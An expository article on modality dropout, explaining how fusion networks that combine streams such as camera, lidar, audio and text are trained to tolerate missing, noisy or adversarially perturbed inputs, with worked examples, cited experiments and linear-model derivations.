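# Modality dropout: training fusion networks to tolerate missing, noisy and attacked input streams

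## Fusion networks, and three ways an input stream can fail

A fusion network is a neural network that makes one prediction from several kinds of data about the same scene or event. Self-driving cars combine camera images with range measurements, and some speech recognisers combine sound with video of the speaker's lips. Each input is called a stream, or modality. Fusion networks usually do better than single-stream networks when every stream is intact, but they often fail when one is missing. To counter this weakness, modality dropout removes whole streams at random during training, so that the network learns to predict from the rest.

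### Streams, and where a network merges them

A car may use a camera and a lidar to find pedestrians. The camera produces a grid of coloured pixels. The lidar measures distances with laser beams and produces a point cloud, a list of the positions where the beams hit something. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (Wei, Qin and colleagues, 2025) names darkness and glare as the camera's main problems, and heavy rain and fog as the lidar's. The lidar records no colour, and an image gives depth less directly and less precisely than a point cloud (*DepthFusion*, 2025). But a pedestrian ten metres ahead normally shows up in both streams, so people hope that one sensor can cover for the other.

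Designers can merge the two streams at different stages. Here x₁ stands for the image, x₂ for the point cloud, E for an encoder (the layers that turn data into features), G for the merging step and H for the layers that produce the answer.

Early fusion merges the data first and computes H(E(G(x₁, x₂))). In PointPainting, an image network scores each pixel for what it probably shows, and each lidar point takes on the scores of the pixel it projects to. One detector then runs on the "painted" points. Middle fusion encodes each stream separately and merges the features, computing H(G(E₁(x₁), E₂(x₂))). BEVFusion does this by putting image and lidar features on a shared map of the road seen from above. Late fusion makes a complete prediction from each stream and merges the predictions, computing G(H₁(E₁(x₁)), H₂(E₂(x₂))). CLOCs runs one detector on the image and another on the point cloud, then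 reconciles their boxes.

The choice of fusion stage affects what happens when a sensor fails. Late fusion can still operate on one stream, according to *DecoratingFusion* (2025), but it merges the streams at the coarsest level and often performs poorly. Early fusion is sensitive to small misalignments between sensors. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026) describes middle fusion as a major paradigm in autonomous driving because it lets the features of the two streams interact directly.

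These labels are used inconsistently, though. Some authors use "late fusion" for a network that merges features just before its last layers, which is middle fusion by the formulas above, and Wei and colleagues mention that people disagree about how to classify PointPainting. Checking what a network merges is therefore safer than relying on its designers' label.

### Absence, random corruption and attack

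Input streams can go missing because of broken sensors, privacy rules or failed transmissions, according to *Deep Multimodal Learning with Missing Modality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The paper gives the example of NASA's Ingenuity helicopter, whose inclinometer failed after extreme temperature cycles on Mars. NASA had to patch the navigation software so the helicopter could fly without the sensor.

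A network with K input streams makes a prediction f(x₁, …, x_K). The correct answer is y, and the loss L is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. We consider the case where stream i fails while the other streams stay clean.

The stream may be absent. The network still needs an input in that position, so the software supplies a placeholder, ⊥, and the network computes f(x₁, …, ⊥, …, x_K). Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026) use this symbol in *Do More Modalities Always Help?* and note that ⊥ can be a block of zeros, a special masking token or a learned vector. The placeholder carries no information about the scene. Partial loss is a different problem. *MuteBench* (2026), a benchmark for medical fusion networks, separates the loss of an entire channel from the loss of a stretch of time within a working one. On one of its datasets, filling the gap with a generative model improved classification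 when a stretch of time was missing but did little when an entire channel was missing.

The stream may be randomly corrupted. The network then computes f(x₁, …, xᵢ + n, …, x_K), where n is noise from a distribution that does not depend on f. Fog and blur are not additive noise, so Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, write a corruption more generally as a function c applied to the input. They measure robustness as the average accuracy over corruptions c drawn roughly as often as they occur in the world.

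Or an adversary may have altered the stream. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, define the single-stream attack as the perturbation

δ* = arg max L(f(x₁, …, xᵢ + δ, …, x_K), y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The attacker chooses the change to stream i, no larger than ε, that makes the loss as large as possible. The subscript p determines how the size of the change is measured. With p = ∞, a common choice, no single number in the input may change by more than ε. For object detection, Yang and colleagues set ε at 16/256, a sixteenth of the range of a pixel. Finding the exact maximum is rarely possible, so the attacker increases the loss in steps, following its gradient and bringing the perturbation back within the limit whenever it exceeds ε.

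Random noise usually has to be much larger than an adversarial perturbation to change a classifier's answer. For affine classifiers, which decide by a weighted sum of the inputs, *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that it must be larger than the smallest perturbation that changes the answer by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of inputs. For an image of 10,000 numbers, that factor is on the order of 100. A classifier that is correct on an image with visible static can therefore still misclassify it after a change too small for a person to notice.

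How close an attacker gets to the worst case depends on what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. The definition also covers attackers who know which defence is in place and adapt to it. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. White-box attackers are less realistic, but they are the right test for a defence. NIST notes that researchers in this field have repeatedly published defences after testing them against weak attackers, and that stronger attacks then broke those defences.

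A study that reports "attacks" may have tested corruption instead. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran five camera-radar networks under eight "camera attacks", which consisted of several kinds of blur and the distortion from an extra lens in front of the camera. An adversary could cause these, for example by aiming sound waves at a camera's stabiliser to produce motion blur. But they were not computed from the network under test, so they count here as harsh corruption, and a network that withstood them could still fail against δ*.

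### Why redundancy is not enough

When one stream is damaged, the remaining streams often still hold enough information for a correct answer, but the network may not use it. Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, show this problem in a model small enough to solve by hand.

Suppose the target is y = β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + β₃z₃. Only the camera records z₁ (such as colour), only the lidar records z₂ (such as depth), and both record z₃ (such as the presence of an object). A linear fusion model receives z₃ twice, with weight g₁ on the camera's copy and g₂ on the lidar's. On clean data, the model can predict y perfectly with any g₁ and g₂ that sum to β₃.

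Let β₃ be 10. One model gives the camera and the lidar a weight of 5 each, while another gives the camera 0 and the lidar 10. Both have zero error on the training set and on a clean test set. Now suppose a fault shifts one sensor's copy of z₃ by 1. The first model is off by 5 whichever sensor is at fault. The second is off by 0 if it is the camera and by 10 if it is the lidar. A designer who looks only at clean accuracy therefore cannot tell which model training has produced.

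The example shows that a lopsided solution is possible, but not that training will find one. Kim and Ghosh point out that the standard least-squares solution divides the shared weight evenly. Deep networks seem less likely to do so. The stream that a trained network relies on most is its dominant stream. One explanation for how it emerges is that all streams learn from the same loss. According to *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026), the stream that reduces the loss fastest dominates the gradient, and the others receive only weak updates.

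Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) proved a version of this in *Modality Competition*. Their network has two streams, each with a one-layer encoder, and passes the sum of the encoders' features to a fixed linear classifier. If gradient descent trains both encoders together, only some of the streams end up with good features, although an encoder trained on either stream alone would have learned them. The stream that ends up with good features is the one that happens to correlate better with its encoder's random starting weights, so the outcome is partly luck. They also trained a network to classify items from pictures and text, then tested the picture encoder on its own. Its accuracy was zero on a few classes, including "fabric", though a network trained only on pictures had some success on them.

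The theorem covers a much simplified network, and real networks vary. *Boosting Multi-modal Model Performance with Adaptive Gradient Modulation* (2023) found that streams often compete, but stresses that a fusion model need not have a dominant stream. The dominant stream is also not always the most informative one. On CREMA-D, a dataset of emotional speech, joint training under-used the video even though it held more information than the sound. One therefore has to measure which stream dominates in a given network. In the camera-radar networks, the camera dominated. Zhou and colleagues found that blurring the image did far more damage than disturbing the radar, which they attribute partly to the networks' strong dependence on camera features.

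Experiments support these concerns about failed streams. Sui and colleagues found that text-and-image models usually did worse when the image was missing than models trained on text alone. Yang and colleagues found that an attack on one stream can defeat a fusion network even when its other streams are clean.

### Measures

Different tasks call for different scores.

| Measure | What it is | Better |
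|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of test examples that the network classifies correctly | Higher |
| F1 (F-measure) | 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of reported items that are right and recall R is the share of true items that the network reports | Higher |
| Jaccard index | Overlap of prediction and truth, divided by everything that either of them covers | Higher |
| Word error rate | Wrong, missing and extra words in a transcript, divided by the number of words actually spoken | Lower |
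| Character error rate | The same, counted in characters | Lower |
| Average precision | Precision averaged over levels of recall, as the detector reports more and more of its less confident finds | Higher |

The Jaccard index suits gestures in video, where timing matters. If a gesture fills frames 1 to 40 and the network marks frames 11 to 50, the two share 30 frames and together cover 50, which gives 0.6. The choice of measure can change the picture considerably. Neverova, Wolf and colleagues (2015), in *ModDrop*, recognised gestures from the sound track alone with an F-measure of about 80% and a Jaccard index of only 0.545. The network mostly identified the right gesture, but people do not speak exactly while they move, so it placed the start and end badly. (For the F-measure, an overlap of 20% was enough to count as a hit.)

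Average precision for object detection depends on a rule for when a predicted box counts as correct, usually a minimum intersection over union (the Jaccard index of the predicted and true boxes). Yang and colleagues required more than 0.7 for cars and more than 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists. Word error rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors.

A fusion network's score with a stream missing is more fairly judged against a single-stream baseline than against its score with all streams present. Suppose a text-and-image classifier falls from 90% to 60% accuracy when the image is missing. Some of that drop may be unavoidable, since the image held information that the text lacks. If a network trained on text alone also reaches 60%, the fusion network is doing about as well as can be expected. If the text-only network reaches 75%, the fusion network is failing to use information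 in the text that could raise its accuracy by 15 points.

### From dropping units to dropping streams

*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) introduced ordinary dropout, which omits each hidden unit with probability 0.5 every time the network processes a training example. No unit can then rely on particular other units being present, so each has to learn a feature that is useful in many combinations.

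Neverova and colleagues applied the same idea to whole streams. Their method, ModDrop, sets an entire stream to zero with a certain probability during training. They wanted it to stop the streams from depending on each other in the wrong ways and to help the network cope with missing streams at test time. ModDrop therefore trains a network for the first of the three failures, and may or may not help with the third.

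Modality dropout might offer some protection against attacks. A network that has often had to predict without the lidar cannot rely on it alone for information that the streams share, so an attacker who controls only the lidar should have less influence. But the network has trained only on intact and blank streams. A blank stream is always the same and easy to distinguish from real data, whereas an attacked stream looks almost exactly like an intact one. The attacker also chooses the change that the network handles worst from all the small changes the limit allows.

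## How streams are dropped, blanked or noised during training

Modality dropout changes what the network receives during training and can leave its architecture and loss as they are. One training step for a network with K streams looks like this:

1. Take a batch of training examples, each with its streams x₁, …, x_K and its correct answer y.
2. For each example, draw a mask m₁, …, m_K. Each mᵢ is 0 with probability pᵢ, the drop rate of stream i, and 1 otherwise.
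3. If every mᵢ is 0, draw again or switch one stream back on, since a network without any input could only learn to guess.
4. Wherever mᵢ is 0, replace xᵢ with the placeholder ⊥.
5. Run the network on the masked examples and compute the loss L.
6. Update the weights to reduce the loss.

After training there is no mask. If a stream really is missing, the software fills its place with the placeholder used in training.

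Zafar, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2026), in *When More Modalities Hurt*, used a version of this procedure to diagnose engine faults in trucks. Their three streams are the technician's written complaint, the sensor readings and the fault codes stored by the truck's electronics. Each stream is dropped independently with probability 0.2, so all three are present in 0.8³ = 51.2% of draws. Exactly one is missing in 3 × 0.2 × 0.8² = 38.4% of draws, and exactly two in 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 9.6%. In the remaining 0.2³ = 0.8%, all three are dropped, and Zafar and colleagues restore the written complaint because it is the most accurate stream on its own. The written complaint therefore appears alone in 4.0% of draws, and each of the other two streams in 3.2%.

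Over many steps, this procedure minimises the average loss over all subsets S of the streams, weighted by how often each subset is drawn: Σ P(S) · L(f(x_S), y). Neverova and colleagues started from a similar objective for ModDrop, which combined the losses for every possible subset. Because K streams have 2^K subsets, drawing one at a time takes much less computation than evaluating the loss for all of them.

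Wu and colleagues, who surveyed 354 papers on missing streams, classify two other approaches separately. Some architectures combine only the available streams and need no placeholder, as Palo, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) do in *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence*. Other methods reconstruct the missing stream. *Robust Multimodal Learning via Cross-Modal Proxy Tokens* (2025) trains a token, computed from the available stream, to approximate the missing stream's features. Both systems also remove streams at random during training, so many of the choices below apply to them too.

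### Which subsets, and for how long

Independent draws need only one drop probability per stream and work for any number of streams, but they rarely produce the hardest cases. Palo and colleagues instead assign a probability to each subset of streams. To recognise an enlarged heart from a chest X-ray, an electrocardiogram and laboratory values, they use all three streams in 25% of draws, each pair in 15% and each single stream in 10%.

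| Streams missing | Independent draws at rate 0.2 | Palo and colleagues, three streams |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2% | 25% |
| One | 38.4% | 45% |
| Two | 9.6% | 30% |
| All | 0.8% (needs repair) | 0% |

The difference grows with the number of streams. For a second task, predicting death within 48 hours from four streams, Palo and colleagues first draw how many streams to remove (none with probability 0.5, one with 0.2, two with 0.2 and three with 0.1), then choose which ones at random. This leaves a single stream in 10% of draws. If each stream were instead dropped independently, keeping all four in half of the examples would require a drop rate of about 0.16, and only 1.4% of draws would leave a single stream.

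AV-HuBERT, a speech model that learns from sound and lip video together, also uses a fixed distribution. Shi, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Audio-Visual Speech Representation by Masked Multimodal Cluster Prediction*, write aₜ and vₜ for the encoded sound and video at time t, and pass on

- [aₜ, vₜ] with probability pₘ,
- [aₜ, 0] with probability (1 − pₘ) · pₐ,
- [0, vₜ] with probability (1 − pₘ) · (1 − pₐ).

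Shi and colleagues set both pₘ and pₐ to 0.5, so the network receives both streams half of the time, sound alone a quarter of the time and video alone a quarter of the time. They drop streams because sound is the dominant one: it is easier to relate to words than lip movements are, and AV-HuBERT's first training targets are computed from sound. They later adapt the network to lip-reading, where it gets no sound, and training on video alone prepares it for that. In their test, the dropout rule lowered the lip-reading word error rate slightly, from 57.0% to 55.3%.

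AV-HuBERT makes one random draw per sequence, so a dropped stream is missing for the whole sequence. If single frames were dropped instead, the network could often fill the gaps from neighbouring frames of the same stream and would seldom have to work without that stream. Speech researchers have tried dropping both single frames and whole sequences of video, since real recordings can lose some frames or all of them.

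In *Sequential Modality Dropout for Robust Multi-Modal Sequential Recommendation*, Yang and Zhang (2026) train a recommender to predict a shopper's next item from the pictures and descriptions of earlier ones. During training, they drop the pictures or the text for the shopper's entire history, because real catalogues lose data in blocks, for instance when a whole category has no descriptions or an image server goes down. The resulting network also coped better with scattered gaps. When they removed pictures and text from individual items at random, 95% of the time, it kept 61% of its full accuracy, against 22% for a network trained without dropout. They did not compare it with a network trained on scattered gaps, so the case for dropping whole histories rests mostly on how real catalogues lose data.

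Training can also include streams that are only partly missing. In *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (2026), each damaged stream loses one or two continuous stretches. These cover between 10% and 60% of the stream in 70% of draws, between 60% and 95% in 25%, and the whole stream in the remaining 5%, for an average loss of about half.

Zafar and colleagues draw one mask for each batch instead of one for each example. This is simple to program and lets the software skip a dropped stream's encoder, but each update then reflects only one subset of the streams. With their 885 examples, five-fold cross-validation, batches of 32 and 80 passes through the data, training takes roughly 1,800 updates, and the sensor readings appear alone in about 60 of them. If each example had its own mask, a typical batch would contain about 16 complete examples,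 12 with one stream missing and 3 with two missing, so most updates would include all three situations.

### Raw input or encoded features

The mask can act on the raw data or on the features the encoders produce. *Input Dropout for Spatially Aligned Modalities* (2020) stacks an extra stream onto the colour channels of an image and sets the extra channels to zero. This takes a few lines of code and needs no separate encoder for each stream, but it only works if the streams line up pixel by pixel.

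With middle fusion, a network can drop encoded features just before merging them. *Learning Contrastive Multimodal Fusion with Improved Modality Dropout for Disease Detection* (Gu, Saito and Ma, 2025) does this with chest scans and tables of patient data. The encoders are pretrained and frozen, so masking the raw scans would mean running a large encoder again for no benefit.

Blanking a stream at the input has a different effect from zeroing its features. A black image normally produces nonzero features, because the encoder's layers add learned constants to their inputs. A network trained with zeroed features may therefore never have processed the features of a black image. If a camera fails by sending black frames, the software has to detect the failure and replace the camera's features with zeros. Otherwise the network receives features outside its training, even though the designers tested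 it with the camera's features zeroed.

The mask also has to be applied before anything mixes the removed data with the rest. Shi and colleagues encountered this problem with a second kind of masking, which hides stretches of the video from AV-HuBERT and trains it to predict the speech content there. The first layer of the video encoder looks at five frames at a time, so the features next to a gap can carry information from inside it. Replacing the stretch with a learned vector gave a lip-reading error rate of 57.8% when they masked the raw frames and 58.2% when they masked the features. They attribute the higher error rate to leakage, though the difference is small. Whole-stream masks avoid this problem as long as they are applied before fusion.

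### What to put in the gap

Zero is the usual placeholder, but its meaning depends on how the software normalises the data. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, zero is black. Many systems first subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, zero then represents medium grey, and black is −2.

The black or grey pixels used to blank an image can also occur in real images. A working camera in a dark tunnel may deliver an almost black image, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the examples of black pixels on a car and grey pixels on a house. *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (2025) points out that a zero in counts of gene activity in single cells can likewise be either a measurement or a gap. A network that has learned to treat zeros as a sign of a missing stream could therefore ignore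 a valid reading.

Zeros also change the size of the sums inside the network. If three streams each add 2 on average to some hidden unit, the unit receives 6 with all streams present and 4 with one zeroed, and later layers must handle both values. *Why Not to Use Zero Imputation?* (2019) found that a network's output can vary considerably with the number of zeroed inputs. Ordinary dropout usually compensates by multiplying the surviving values by 1/(1 − p), where p is the drop rate. Yang and Zhang deliberately omit this scaling. With their drop rate of 0.3 and two streams, the network receives both streams intact in 49% of training examples, so it has already trained on complete inputs like those at test time and needs no correction.

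A dropped stream can also be replaced with its average over the training set. *Knockout* (2024) compared three placeholders for a network that outlines tumours in several kinds of medical image, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. The mean image did best, and a constant image of zeros generally did better than a constant image of −1. This is somewhat surprising, because no real image could contain −1, which makes it the easiest of the three to tell from real data. *Knockout* suggests that values outside the normal range may make gradients unstable.

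A learned token removes the need to choose a fill value by hand. It is a vector that stands in for the missing features, and gradient descent adjusts it along with the network's weights. *Exploring Missing Modality in Multimodal Egocentric Datasets* (2024) repeats one such token to fill every position of the missing stream. Gu and colleagues also replaced zeros with learned tokens and report a further improvement, but the differences are mostly in the third decimal place and come from a single random seed. Mohapatra, Sui and colleagues (2026) have a neater solution for wearable sensors in *Source-Learned Reliance for Selective Test-Time Adaptation of Multimodal Time Series*. They first turn each signal into a string of symbols, and they reserve one symbol that no actual reading can produce to mean "missing".

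*Self-attention fusion for audiovisual emotion recognition with incomplete data* (2022) describes three variants of modality dropout: replacing one stream with zeros, weakening it, and corrupting it with noise. Noise has no fixed value, so the network has to learn to detect from the content whether the stream is usable. Kim and Ghosh train on whichever noised stream raises the loss most.

Shi and colleagues masked stretches of video by replacing them with real frames from elsewhere in the same recording. This gave a lip-reading error rate of 55.3%, compared with 57.8% when the replacement was a learned vector and 57.9% when it was Gaussian noise. They argue that the network must first detect which frames were replaced, and that this is harder with realistic frames and teaches it more about the images.

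If a dropped stream is always replaced with the same constant, the network can learn to ignore the stream when it is blank and rely on it otherwise. That rule fails when the stream contains noise or substituted frames, so these are closer to an attack, although they are drawn at random rather than chosen to cause errors.

### Telling the network what is missing

An availability mask gives the network m₁, …, m_K as extra inputs, so it can distinguish real zeros from missing streams. A black image then means a dark scene if m = 1 and a missing camera if m = 0. Palo and colleagues use such indicators within a stream, pairing 50 laboratory values with 50 bits that record which are missing. Zafar and colleagues do the same for individual sensor readings, over 80% of which are missing in their data. For whole streams, however, their network gets no mask and has to infer absence from the zeros.

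The network needs an availability mask at test time. Setting the mask is easy when a cable is unplugged or a file is absent, but harder when a camera freezes or sends plausible garbage. Such a stream would probably still be marked "present", and the network would process it as it learned to process any available stream. An attacked stream also counts as present. The mask therefore helps with missing streams but not with noisy or attacked ones, unless a separate detector sets it.

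Mohapatra and colleagues add such a detector. It flags streams that look abnormal, and the system either replaces them with the "missing" symbol or keeps them at reduced strength. On one activity-recognition dataset, always replacing the flagged streams lowered the F1 score to 0.68, from 0.92 with no intervention. A damaged stream can still carry information that the others lack, so removing it can hurt performance even when the network has been well trained to work without it. The researchers tested random and synthetic sensor faults, which a detector of abnormal signals has a fair chance of catching, but a small adversarial perturbation may not look abnormal.

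### How often to drop each stream

Published drop rates range from 10% in ModDrop to 80% for some streams in newer adaptive schemes. A higher rate trains the network more on missing streams and less on complete input. *AffectVerse* (2026) measured this trade-off at three rates on an emotion-recognition model. Without dropout, the model performed best on complete inputs, but the gap between complete and incomplete inputs was 5.12%. A 15% drop rate lowered performance on complete inputs by 0.57% and shrank the gap by 63%. A 30% rate lowered performance on complete inputs by 1.95% and shrank the gap to 0.66%.

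A higher drop rate does not always make a network more tolerant of missing streams. Yang and Zhang measured how often the shopper's actual next item was among the top ten recommendations. On a difficult catalogue of beauty products, with text missing, this hit rate was 0.31% for a network trained without dropout, 0.57% at a drop rate of 0.3 and 0.48% at a rate of 0.5. The higher rate also did worse on complete inputs.

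The same experiment shows why the share of performance retained can mislead. When Yang and Zhang added a loss for reconstructing each stream from the other, the network kept 98% of its hit rate when text was removed, up from 90%. However, the hit rate without text fell from 0.57% to 0.51%. The ratio rose only because the hit rate with complete inputs fell further, from 0.63% to 0.52%.

Streams can have different dropout rates. If a designer knows which stream will be missing in use, it makes sense to drop that one during training. *Input Dropout for Spatially Aligned Modalities* assumes that only the colour image will be available at test time, so one version of its method drops only the extra stream, with probability 0.5. The other version may drop either stream, with probability 0.33.

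Without such knowledge, the best drop rate for the dominant stream is unclear. Dropping it often forces the network to learn from the others. But it may be dominant because it holds the most information, and *Exploring Missing Modality in Multimodal Egocentric Datasets* warns that a high drop rate on an information-dense stream can hurt performance.

### Schedules and adaptive rates

Many recent methods start with complete inputs and gradually raise the drop rate, so that the network learns the task before it trains on incomplete ones. For example, the sentiment model with partial gaps initially caps the share of missing input at 30%, then raises the cap to 100% over the first 30% of training.

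Mohapatra and colleagues combine a schedule with separate rates for each stream. Their base rate is zero for the first 20% of training, rises in a straight line until the halfway point and then stays at its maximum. (*MuteBench* gives that maximum as 40% for MAESTRO, one of the three architectures they used.) They then distribute the base rate over the M streams according to

pⱼ = min(p_cap, M · p_base · rⱼ).

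Here rⱼ is stream j's share of the recent gradients, measured at the layer where each stream enters the network. A large share suggests that the network is currently learning a lot from that stream. Suppose there are five streams, with a base rate of 0.4 and gradient shares of 0.35, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. The drop rates are then 0.70, 0.50, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.20, if none exceeds the cap. Their average is still 0.4, but most examples now lack the stream with the largest gradient share.

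In one activity-recognition network, both accelerometers ended up with a rate of 0.80 and the skin thermometer with 0.17. Removing an accelerometer hurt performance more than removing the thermometer, so the gradients were a reasonable guide to the sensors' importance in that network. They are still only a proxy, since their size also depends on details such as layer width.

With 40% of the streams missing, the adaptive scheme raised the F1 score by an average of 14.5 points across three architectures, compared with each one's own recommended training. The average gain was about 20 points for ShaSpec and 18 for Flex-MoE, but only 5.5 for MAESTRO, and most of that came from a single dataset. On complete inputs, the scheme sometimes raised the score and sometimes lowered it. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to unequal rates, because the recommended training may differ in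 other respects.

Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, target the dominant stream more directly. Their two-armed robot receives camera images, a written instruction and motor current readings. At each training step, they measure the share of the network's attention that each stream receives. At the next step, they drop the stream with the largest share with some probability, separately for each example. That probability reaches 0.6 after 60,000 steps, then falls from 0.6 to zero between steps 240,000 and 300,000. Training therefore ends on complete inputs, whereas Mohapatra and colleagues keep dropping streams until the end.

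After training with targeted dropout, the robot completed 15 of 30 trials with its cameras working, and also 15 of 30 when each round of planning had a 10% chance of losing all camera images. Without dropout, it completed 14 trials with working cameras and 2 with the image losses. When the dropped stream was chosen at random during training, it completed only 4 of 30 trials with working cameras, which looks like a strong argument for targeting.

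But the targeted version also had an extra loss term that rewards evenly spread attention, and the random version did not. Before dropping began, this term alone had brought the attention shares for language, vision and motor currents to 0.29, 0.37 and 0.34. Dropping then pushed vision down to 0.19, but by the end of training all three shares had returned to their earlier values. The extra term may therefore explain much of the balance in the final network. Shikada and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison cannot separate the effect of this term from that of targeted dropping.

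*Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (2017), which applied sensor dropping to driving, listed adaptive dropping rates as future work. Newer methods use entropy, a measure of uncertainty, during training to decide for each batch whether to drop a stream. According to *MSNN-LINet* (2026), such methods can respond to the difficulty of individual examples, unlike fixed schedules, but they need additional classifiers.

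### Random drops or a paired loss

With random drops, each example contributes either a complete or a reduced input to a given update. A paired loss uses both. For two streams, Gu and colleagues minimise

L = −log p(y | x₁, x₂) − λ [log p(y | x₁, ⊥) + log p(y | ⊥, x₂)],

where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer and λ is 1. Every update then covers all the subsets, which makes the gradient less noisy and removes the need for a drop rate. The price is more computation. Two streams have three non-empty subsets, but ten have 1,023. Gu and colleagues can afford it because only the small fusion module runs more than once.

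Their gain over random drops was slight. For detecting blood clots in the lung from both streams, AUROC rose from 0.836 to 0.840. AUROC is the probability that the network ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it.

Palo and colleagues use a compromise that needs less computation, with one complete and one randomly reduced input per example. For the heart task, the predictions from these inputs each contribute half of the main loss. A further term, with a weight of 0.25, penalises the squared difference between the two predictions. This term treats the complete-input prediction as a fixed target, so it pulls only the reduced-input prediction towards the other. Otherwise, the network could also reduce the difference by making the complete-input prediction worse.

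On the task of predicting death within 48 hours, their system reached an average AUROC of 0.798 over all incomplete sets of streams, compared with 0.775 for a network with ordinary modality dropout. The two systems also fuse their streams differently, so the paired loss can account for only part of the improvement.

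## What the mathematics says about dropped streams and crafted ones

Neverova and colleagues' objective for ModDrop gives every subset of streams equal weight in the total loss. Random dropping only approximates this, because some subsets come up far more often than others. If training keeps each of K streams with probability p, a particular subset of j streams comes up with probability pʲ(1 − p)ᴷ⁻ʲ. With four streams and ModDrop's drop rate of 10%, all four are present in 65.6% of draws, and any given stream is alone in only 0.09%. Equal weighting would give each of the 15 non-empty subsets 6.7%. The two weightings agree only at p = 1/2, so the trained solution can depend on p.

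### The expected loss of a linear model

In a linear model the effect of dropping can be worked out exactly. The prediction is a sum of one contribution per stream. Stream k contributes sₖ = wₖ · xₖ, its inputs multiplied by their weights, and S is the sum of all the contributions. Dropping multiplies each sₖ by δₖ, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The resulting prediction has mean pS. Each δₖ has variance p(1 − p), so the prediction has variance p(1 − p) Σ sₖ². The expected squared error is the squared error of the mean plus the variance:

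E[(y − Σ δₖsₖ)²] = (y − pS)² + p(1 − p) Σ sₖ².

The second term penalizes uneven reliance on the streams. If two streams together contribute 10, the sum of their squared contributions is 100 when one stream supplies all 10 and 50 when each supplies 5.

Since Σ sₖ² equals S² minus all the products of contributions from different streams, the same loss can also take this form:

p(y − S)² − p(1 − p) Σₖ≠ₘ sₖsₘ + (1 − p)y².

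The last term contains no weights, so it doesn't affect training. The remaining terms are p times the ordinary loss, minus a reward for streams whose contributions have the same sign. Neverova and colleagues derived a similar expression for a one-layer network with sigmoid outputs, which squash a score into the range from 0 to 1. They needed two approximations, whereas the squared-loss version is exact. Their cross-stream term also includes the slope of the sigmoid, σ′. The paper gives this slope as σ/(1 − σ), but it should be σ(1 − σ). The slope is largest when the output is 0.5 and shrinks as the output approaches 0 or 1, which fits their remark that the effect weakens with saturation.

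The cross-stream term matters only if the streams are correlated. For uncorrelated streams with zero mean, the products average to zero, so dropping leaves the linear model's best weights unchanged, which makes sense because no other stream could stand in for the missing one. For positively correlated streams, the term favours weights that make both contribute in the same direction. Neverova and colleagues describe this as "soft ties" between the weights.

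Kim and Ghosh's camera-and-lidar model shows both cases. Suppose colour, depth and the shared quantity are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. At p = 0.8, dropping does not change the weights on colour and depth, each recorded by only one sensor. Without dropping, the shared quantity's total weight of 10 could be divided between the sensors in any way, but dropping gives each sensor a weight of 5.56.

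These formulas average over all possible masks, but training draws a new mask at every step. Clara, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber (2024) studied gradient descent with ordinary dropout in linear regression and found a subtler relationship between dropout and such penalties, because the random masks interact with the path of the descent. The averaged loss shows which solution dropout favours, but a training run may end up somewhat away from it.

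### Two copies of the same stream

Suppose two streams carry the same number x, and the target is x. If neither stream is ever dropped, any two weights that sum to 1 give zero loss, as in Kim and Ghosh's model, so (½, ½) and (1, 0) are equally good.

Deeper networks can stay close to the lopsided solution for part of their training. *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* (2024) calculates how long a network relies on one stream before it starts to learn from the other. The later the network merges its streams, the longer this phase lasts.

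With dropping, the expected loss, divided by the average of x², is

p²(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + p(1 − p)(1 − w₁)² + p(1 − p)(1 − w₂)² + (1 − p)².

The four terms cover the cases where both streams are present, only the first is, only the second is, and neither is. Setting the derivatives to zero gives a single solution, w₁ = w₂ = 1/(1 + p). At p = 0.8, both weights are 0.556 and the loss is 0.111, compared with 0.2 for the weights (1, 0). As p approaches 1, both weights approach ½. Equal weights therefore give a lower loss than (1, 0) even when streams are very rarely dropped, although the difference becomes small.

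The solution is a compromise because the same weights are used in every case. At p = 0.8 the model predicts 1.11x when both streams are present and 0.56x when one is missing. *Why Not to Use Zero Imputation?* describes this sensitivity to the number of zeros. Rescaling the surviving streams by 1/p during training, as in ordinary dropout, does not remove the sensitivity. The weights become p/(1 + p), and the predictions on unscaled test inputs become 0.89x and 0.44x. These errors matter if the network is estimating a distance, but not if only the sign of the prediction is used.

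A single-stream baseline would predict x exactly. An undropped fusion model predicts only x/2 when one copy is missing, even if it relies equally on both copies. Sui and colleagues found such a shortfall in text-and-image networks in 26 of 27 combinations of architecture and dataset. Removing the image lowered the F1 score by 4.7 points on average. The largest loss was 20.3 points, in a network with cross-attention, where the features of one stream determine what the network takes from the other. Networks that mix their streams less closely tended to lose less.

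An availability mask makes the compromise unnecessary. A network that receives m₁ and m₂ can compute (m₁x₁ + m₂x₂)/(m₁ + m₂), which equals x whenever at least one stream is present. The network has to use the mask to change the weights on the streams, because if a linear model received m₁ and m₂ only as two more inputs, they could only shift its prediction by an amount that doesn't depend on x.

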